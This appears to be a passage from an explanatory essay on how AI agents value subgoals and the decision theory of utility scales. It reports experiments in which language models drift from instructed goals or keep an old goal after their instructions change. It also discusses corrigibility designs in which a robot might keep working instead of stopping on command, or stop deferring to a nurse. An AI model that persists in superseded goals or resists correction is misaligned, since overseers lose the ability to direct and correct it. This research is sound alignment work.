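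### When a means is rewarded as an end

A subgoal can also persist because the reward function rewards it as a final goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. Their example has three states, which the hospital robot can illustrate. The robot waits for an order, which takes 98 steps on average and earns nothing. It then holds the key for one step, at a reward of −1, and delivers the medicine for a reward of 200. The cycle takes 100 steps on average and earns 199, or 1.99 per step. The robot could also stand still with the key forever, earning −1 per step.

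Now suppose the reward function mistakenly pays 10 for every step with the key, a twentieth of the reward for delivery. The full cycle earns 210, or 2.1 per step, but standing still with the key earns 10 per step. The robot will never deliver anything, which is the worst possible result by the true reward. Any payment above about 2.02 would have the same effect. (A potential-based shaping reward would not, because the robot could not collect it repeatedly by standing still.)

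Designers can make this mistake by accident. A common way to learn a reward function is to ask people which of two short pieces of behaviour they prefer, and assume they chose the one with more reward. But a nurse who prefers to see the robot pick up the key is probably thinking of the delivery to follow. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge single steps partly by what they expect to come later, the learned reward for each state equals that state's value plus a constant. The method would then reward getting the key for its own sake, turning a human subgoal into an AI's final goal, as Yudkowsky warned.

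The proofs of disastrous outcomes apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble where agents can only rarely reach the real reward but can stay at the intermediate step indefinitely. If the robot had to give up the key after one step, the mistaken reward would do little harm.

### Whether language models value means for what they lead to

Language models have no list of final goals to inspect, so some researchers infer utilities from the models' answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of described states of the world, drawn from a set of 500. They asked the models to choose one state from each pair, then fitted a utility to each state. A single set of utilities predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

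Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether the models valued intermediate states for what they led to. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two endings. Suppose the good ending has a utility of 10 and the bad one 0, and the starting states have a 70 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of leading to the good ending. A model that values the starting states only as means should give them utilities of 7 and 2. The researchers measured how far each model's utilities were from the best fit of this kind, and found that the gap shrank as models became more capable. The fit was much worse when they used unrealistic probabilities, so that working hard made promotion less likely.

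This shows that the utilities match the usual connections between such states, but not that the models would update the utilities if those connections changed. Someone who had come to value hard work for its own sake might also rank it between being promoted and being passed over. In a revaluation test, researchers would tell the model that hard work no longer leads to promotion at this firm, then check whether the utility of working hard fell while the utility of promotion stayed the same.

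The question Mazeika and colleagues asked is also ambiguous. A model asked which state of the world it would prefer could take this to mean which news would be more welcome, and the dispute over Jeffrey's theory shows that something can be welcome news without being a useful means. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) contrasts such stated preferences with those that models reveal in their choices, and reports that Yamin and colleagues (2026) found only moderate coherence in the revealed ones.

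Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's stated utilities affect the quality of its work. They first repeated the pairwise questions with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. If the outcome were a goal for the model, writing well would be a subgoal, and the model should put more effort into it when the outcome has a higher utility.

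Other language models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes. The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models that wrote the entries could do better work, since entries written with an added direct appeal for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time. Outcomes also had some effect, because entries written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries with no cause attached.

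One explanation is that the models' preferences between outcomes don't make them value the work that would bring those outcomes about. Another is that the models did not believe in the sponsor. Either way, well-ordered stated utilities are weak evidence that a model has goals that could give its subgoals value.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, instead observed behaviour in a situation much like the hospital robot's. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, to cross a grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. It made few mistaken moves, but 75 per cent of them took it towards the key.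 In another grid, which had two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67 per cent of the time.

The key had never been useful in those runs, so a value stored earlier in the task can't explain why the model moved towards it. The instructions explained what keys and doors were for, which may have prompted the model to seek the key. The model may also have learned from its training data that keys in games are usually worth having. Some of the mistaken moves would have led towards the key's square even if that square had been empty.

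### Returning from a temporary goal

In the most direct tests, researchers give a language model a subgoal, tell it when to stop pursuing it, and observe what it does next. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The final goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. As a step towards that goal, the models were instructed to maximize profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. They then had to recognize that the fund had reached that size and switch to buying low-emission stocks and selling high-emission ones.

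Arike and colleagues looked for early signs of "intrinsification", in which an AI adopts a means as a permanent goal. They measured drift in two ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and relative to a run without the profit phase. Drift through action is how much smaller a share of its budget the model puts into the right stocks. If that share is 80 per cent in the comparison run and 60 per cent after the profit phase, the drift is 0.2. Drift through inaction is how much larger a share of its final portfolio is still in the wrong stocks.

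Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no drift through action in any of 240 runs, and very little through inaction, even after 64 steps pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, and drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action.

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main problem. In another version, they replaced everything the model had said and done in that phase with meaningless text. The more of this text there was, the worse the model later did at its task. It was probably continuing the pattern it saw rather than pursuing a new goal, and a model that keeps buying profitable stocks may be doing the same. Arike and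 colleagues regard this evidence as suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

The models' statements suggest that more than imitation was involved. When the fund's stakeholders also pressed for profit after the switch, GPT-4o mini usually named a goal other than the one in its instructions when asked at the end what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. But a model can also infer its goal from its recent trades. The experiments also don't test whether a subgoal acquired in training would persist, because all these goals came from instructions.

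In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though these are now well behind the strongest ones. This time low emissions were the temporary goal and profit was the final one. Most of the newer models recognized when to switch goals and drifted little afterwards. They did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini partway through and could see its trades. When the temporary phase had lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps of taking over.

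The other models usually named the right goal and invested each new budget correctly, but failed to sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift because the instructions required the models to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, and the same models had done so in other tests. But a model that still had the old goal would probably keep buying the old kind of stock, so the failure to sell looks more like neglect.

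Neglect could also explain part of the effect of longer phases. Suppose the budget is the same every quarter, prices never change, and a model buys only the right stocks for ten quarters after the switch but never sells anything. If the temporary phase lasted 16 quarters, 16/26 of the portfolio (62 per cent) will be in the wrong stocks. If it lasted 32 quarters, the share will be 32/42 (76 per cent). The drift score is higher after the longer phase even though the model has no attachment to the old goal in either case.

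The old goal persisted more clearly when Menon and colleagues replaced the instructions themselves after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the original goal of profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before answering usually switched to the new one. It is unclear whether the models that kept the old goal had detected the change. A model's existing values may also matter. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents break some kinds of instruction much more readily than others, and identified the agents' values as one factor, along with outside pressure and the length of the preceding work.

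Menon and colleagues also tested a simulated emergency room, where the model had to put insured patients first and then faced pressure to prioritize by medical need. In a version with a temporary goal, only Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think the other models recovered mainly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. Another difference may be that patients leave the queue when doctors see them, so the effects of old decisions disappear by themselves, while unwanted stocks stay in the portfolio until the model sells them.

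## Whether an agent needs one complete utility scale

Most of the designs described so far put all of an agent's goals on one scale, but some don't. Thornley's robot has no preference between working days of different lengths, and Khan and Lespérance's agent never gives up a higher goal for any amount of a lower one. The dispute is over whether agents like these make mistakes that a single scale would prevent.

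### The axioms and the theorem

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences a single scale can represent. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities, and set four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
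- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when the risk of Z is small enough, but not when the risk is large enough.

An agent meets all four conditions if and only if some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Its preferences determine that function except for its unit and zero point. The agent does not have to calculate utilities, and the theorem gives no reason why it should meet the conditions.

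People's preferences often violate the axioms of expected utility theory. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. When the 66 per cent chance of $2,400 that both options share is removed, many of the same people violate the independence axiom by preferring a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400.

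### A money pump

The usual argument for the conditions is that an agent that violates them will pay for something it could have had for nothing. The argument is easiest to make against cyclic preferences. An agent that compares goals in pairs can have such preferences, which storing one number per goal would rule out. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, points out that company boards can have cyclic preferences because they decide by majority vote.

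Suppose three modules in the hospital robot vote on its next job. The first ranks medicine above linen above meals, the second ranks linen above meals above medicine, and the third ranks meals above medicine above linen. By two votes to one, the robot prefers medicine to linen, linen to meals, and meals to medicine. It starts with the medicine round, and each change of job uses 1 unit of charge. If it values each improvement more than 1 unit of charge, it will change to meals, then to linen, then back to medicine. It will then have the same job it started with and 3 fewer units of charge.

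A robot that knew about all three offers could avoid this. It would foresee that taking linen leads back to medicine with less charge, so it would change to meals and stop there. But Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a sequence that works even against an agent with foresight. For the robot, a dispatcher could make these offers in order, ending the sequence as soon as the robot accepts one:

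1. Keep the medicine round, for 1 unit of charge.
2. Take linen.
3. Take meals.

If the robot refuses all three offers, it keeps the medicine round and loses no charge. But it reasons backwards from the third offer, where it would choose meals over medicine. The second offer is therefore a choice between linen and meals, and it would take linen. That makes the first offer a choice between linen and medicine with 1 unit less charge, and the robot gives up the unit to keep medicine.

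### Gaps in an agent's preferences

An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a preferential gap. If it is indifferent, a small improvement to either option makes it prefer that option, but if it has a gap, a small improvement may not be enough. Completeness rules out gaps but allows indifference. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when the egg comes with an extra dollar.

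In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau shows that removing completeness from a standard list of axioms leaves an agent with a set of expected-utility functions instead of one. The agent prefers X to Y when every function in the set ranks X above Y.

Suppose the robot has no preference between doing the medicine round and keeping a lonely patient company, and would still have none if either option left it with 1 unit more or less charge. A dispatcher offers to switch it from the medicine round to keeping the patient company, and then back to the medicine round with 1 unit less charge. The robot may accept both offers, because it never gives up an option it prefers to the one it gets. It would then be worse off than when it started, with the same task and less charge. But its preferences don't require it to accept the offers.

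Thornley's remedy is a rule that an agent should remember which options it has turned down and not later choose anything it likes less than one of them. The robot has given up the medicine round at full charge, so it will not take the same round with less charge, and it stays with the patient. This does not go against any of its preferences, because it has none between the patient and the worse medicine round. Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. The rule can't help the robot with cyclic preferences, because once that robot refused the dispatcher's first offer, the rule would forbid every option it had left.

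AI safety researchers had often written that "coherence theorems" show that capable agents must maximize expected utility. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none of them shows this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey do not mention exploitation. The Complete Class Theorem concerns policies that are worse than some available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that are sure to lose, only restrict an agent's beliefs.

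### Replies to Thornley

One commenter on Thornley's essay objected to its title, saying that the theorems are real and relevant, and asked for a concrete example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. The objection is partly about wording, since Thornley accepts the theorems and denies only that they rule out gaps in preferences. The request for an example is fair, and a proof that such an agent could avoid losses doesn't provide one.

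Gustafsson has a money pump that does force an agent with gaps to pay, given two assumptions. The agent considers only the options still open to it, and it avoids any risk of a worse result that brings no chance of a better one. The robot again starts with the medicine round, and the dispatcher offers:

1. the medicine round with 1 unit less charge
2. the medicine round with 2 units less
3. the patient
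4. the patient with 1 unit less

If the robot refuses every offer, it keeps the medicine round at full charge. At the last offer, it might choose either way. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave it with the patient and less charge, and could not lead to anything it prefers to the patient, so it would accept the third offer. At the second offer, it might again choose either way. Refusing the first offer could therefore make it lose 2 units of charge, and could not lead to anything it prefers to losing 1. So it accepts the first offer and gives up 1 unit to keep a round it could have kept at full charge.

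With Thornley's rule, the robot can safely refuse the first offer, because it will then never settle for losing 2 units. The rule lets a refused option influence a later choice. Gustafsson rejects this because the refused option is a sunk cost, like money already spent on a bad film. That is a reasonable view of what rationality requires, but it is weaker as a prediction about AI, because an engineer could build the rule into a robot.

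In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that agents with gaps in their preferences would do better to fill them. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and exchange it only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom if they can't exchange it directly for pepperoni.

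Suppose John and David could replace mushroom with anchovy on 20 evenings in 100, which John would veto, and anchovy with pepperoni on 40 others, which David would veto. If John gives up his veto completely and David gives up his with a probability of one half, they will on average have 20 fewer mushroom pizzas, 20 more pepperoni pizzas and the same number with anchovy. Both gain, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The agreement gives the pair a complete ranking, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a single agent with gaps in its preferences has a similar reason to fill them.

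Thornley replied that the loss comes from judging each exchange separately. A pair that knew pepperoni would follow anchovy could accept both exchanges without ranking everything. Wentworth answered that an agent can plan ahead and still not know which offers it will get, which is more realistic than knowing the full sequence. Thornley also conceded that nothing in the rule makes an agent want to keep its gaps, which matters for designs that rely on them.

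*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) extends Thornley's side of the argument to uncertain events. It proves that an agent can keep gaps in its preferences and still never follow a plan that was worse than another available plan, if it chooses between whole plans and remembers which ones it has passed over. The essay also considers whether the agent's choices would gradually fill the gaps. It compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but either direction was acceptable at the start. A critic replied that the agent still completes its preferences, but at the first step instead of gradually. This criticism is serious for a robot that should stay neutral about its off switch all day, if the first step commits the robot to one answer.

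Bales suspects that the money pump argument for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to predict behaviour, but doubts that advanced AI will avoid every money pump. Few people will know an AI's exact preferences and also control the goods needed to exploit them, and those who do could often use lies or threats instead. Checking that all of an AI's preferences fit together takes effort that could instead go into improving it in other ways.

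Gaps in preferences also matter for designs that learn goals from people. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* notes that developers usually train language models on forced choices between two answers. Suppose a nurse values both speed and quiet and can't rank a fast, noisy round against a slow, quiet one. Forced to choose, the nurse may pick speed on Monday and quiet on Tuesday. A robot that assumes complete preferences will treat the inconsistency as an error, and if it is also certain of its own estimate, it will stop deferring to the nurse. Letting the nurse answer "I can't compare them" keeps the robot from mistaking the gap for irrationality.

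### Strict priority

An agent with strict priorities compares options by its most important goal and considers the next goal only if they tie. Its preferences can be complete and transitive, but they violate continuity. Suppose Khan and Lespérance's agent gives wealth priority over happiness. Weights of 2 for wealth and 1 for happiness would correctly rank outcomes that are sure to happen, but not gambles. A 51 per cent chance of wealth without happiness scores 1.02, while a 50 per cent chance of wealth with certain happiness scores 2. The agent with strict priorities still takes the first gamble because it offers the higher chance of wealth.

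Designers may want this for commands that no task should override. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 1,000 for stopping on command, and each delivery is worth 100. It will stop with nine deliveries left but carry on with eleven. No finite bonus is large enough for an unlimited number of tasks, and an infinite bonus makes all obedient plans equally good, so the robot could not choose between them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* therefore recommends giving each plan two scores and comparing the task scores only when the scores for obedience are equal. (The design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* imitates this with finite weights by limiting what the task can be worth.)

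Under strict priority, lower goals matter only when options tie exactly on the higher goal, and such ties are rare when the higher goal involves risk. If avoiding collisions has strict priority, the robot will arrive an hour late to reduce the chance of a collision from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million. Staying at its charging station would be safer still, so it may never deliver anything. Bales notes that such an agent will pay a fixed price to avoid a risk, however small the risk becomes. The agent gets a lower risk for its payment, so this isn't a true money pump, and no one has found a true one against agents that violate continuity. People who say they would never risk their lives for $10 will still cross a street to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

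Plans often tie on the higher goal if it is a clear yes-or-no matter within the agent's control. Every plan in which the robot stops when told to may score the same for obedience, so the robot chooses among them by how well they do the task. But if the plans differ even slightly in how likely the robot is to receive the command, the robot will choose by that difference alone.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, let lower-priority goals decide near ties. Their agent keeps every action whose value for the first goal is within a small tolerance, τ, of the best, then chooses among these by the second goal. In the long run, it loses at most τ / (1 − γ) on the first goal, where γ is the discount factor. If τ is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, it can lose up to 1. They prove that the agent learns the strictly correct policy if τ is smaller than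 every difference in value between actions, but designers usually can't know in advance whether it is. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, report that several earlier methods had no such guarantee, because the Bellman equation doesn't apply to them, and that some never reached the goal.

A tolerance can also bring back cycles. Suppose three routes score 1.000, 0.992 and 0.984 for safety and 1, 2 and 3 for delivery. With a tolerance of 0.01, a robot that compares two routes at a time prefers the second to the first and the third to the second. But it prefers the first to the third, because their safety scores differ by 0.016. Gustafsson describes the same problem in a coffee drinker who can taste the difference made by two lumps of sugar but not by one.

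### Comparing rival goals

An agent with a complete scale for each possible goal may still lack a common scale for comparing values across goals. Suppose the robot considers two accounts of the ward's needs equally likely. On the first, act *a* is worth 1 and act *b* is worth 0. On the second, *a* is worth 0 and *b* is worth 2. The robot should choose *b*, because its expected value is 1 and that of *a* is 0.5. Multiplying the first account's numbers by 10 changes none of the preferences it describes, but it raises the expected value of *a* to 5, so the robot should now choose *a*.

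Watching people can't settle which version is right, because both predict the same choices. A designer who sets the scale also decides how readily the robot defers by asking a question before it acts. Suppose asking would reveal the correct account but cause a delay that matters only if the second account is correct, in which case it lowers utility by 1.5. With the original numbers, asking is worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, less than the 1 from choosing *b* immediately. After the multiplication, asking is worth 6 − 0.75 = 5.25, more than the 5 from choosing *a*.

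One remedy is to set the worst option at 0 and the best at 1 on each account. The two acts then tie at 0.5. But suppose the robot could also do *c*, which is worth 0 on the first account and −18 on the second. On the second account, *a* rises to 0.9, so *a* now beats *b* by 0.95 to 0.5, even though no one would choose *c*. Giving both accounts the same standard deviation has the same fault here, since adding *c* turns a tie into a clear win for *a*. Basing the scale on every possible outcome would keep it from changing with the available options, but one extreme outcome could shrink all ordinary differences on that account to almost nothing. This method also fails if utility has no upper or lower limit.

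Another remedy is to use something both accounts value, such as an hour of a patient's sleep, as the unit. This works if sleep matters equally on both. If the ward needs quiet on one account and speed on the other, the accounts probably differ on how much sleep matters.

A bargaining rule needs no common unit. Suppose the robot chooses *a* with probability p, and doing nothing is worth 0 on both accounts. The expected gains are p and 2(1 − p). The Nash bargaining rule maximizes their product, 2p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Multiplying the first account's values by 10 multiplies every product by 10, so the best p is unchanged. But the answer depends on what happens if the bargain fails, and it doesn't reflect how much is at stake on each account. In the rule's simple form, it also doesn't reflect which account is more probable.

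The robot could instead leave two options unranked whenever the accounts disagree about their order. The scale then doesn't matter, but if the accounts disagree about *a* and *b*, the robot can't rank them even when one account is 99 per cent likely to be correct.

### Keeping to a plan

An agent may have a complete utility scale at every moment and still undo its own plans, because the scale changes over time. If the scale changes because of new information, the agent should usually revise its plan. It is harder to decide what the agent should do when the scale changes without new information.

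Suppose the robot counts immediate rewards in full and all later rewards at half. At nine in the morning it can load its trolley for an evening delivery worth 100, which uses 5 units of utility. To make the delivery it must also recharge at noon, but a small errand worth 60 will be available then. At nine, the delivery counts as 50 and the errand as 30, so the robot plans to recharge. At noon, the errand counts as 60 and the delivery still counts as 50. Compared with the errand, recharging was worth 20 in the morning and is now worth −10. (Multiplying by the same discount factor for every hour of delay would not cause this reversal.)

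Decision theorists distinguish three ways an agent can plan a series of choices. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* applies them to agents with gaps in their preferences. A naive agent chooses the plan that looks best and reconsiders at every step. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will later choose and plans around that. A resolute agent, as the philosopher Edward McClennen described it in 1990, chooses the best plan at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers something else.

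| The robot | What it does | Value at nine o'clock |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Loads the trolley, then runs the errand | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| Sophisticated | Leaves the trolley empty and runs the errand | 30 |
| Resolute | Loads the trolley, recharges and delivers | 50 − 5 = 45 |

The resolute robot does best by the morning's standard, but at noon it gives up 60 for something it values at 50. This violates Gustafsson's principle that only the options still open should matter. Thornley's memory rule is less demanding, since it only settles choices between options that the agent can't rank. A sophisticated robot could also get 45 if it could remove the temptation, for instance by asking the dispatcher at nine to give the errand to another robot.

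A robot that uses resolute choice can still respond to news, because its plan can include instructions such as "run the errand if the ward cancels the delivery". But a designer can't list every surprise, and a robot that keeps to its plan in cases the designer didn't foresee may go on pursuing a subgoal that no longer has a purpose. Commitment is especially risky if the technician changes the robot's final goal at noon. The robot should carry on with the old plan according to the goal it had that morning, so the designer has to make the plan itself allow for such a correction.
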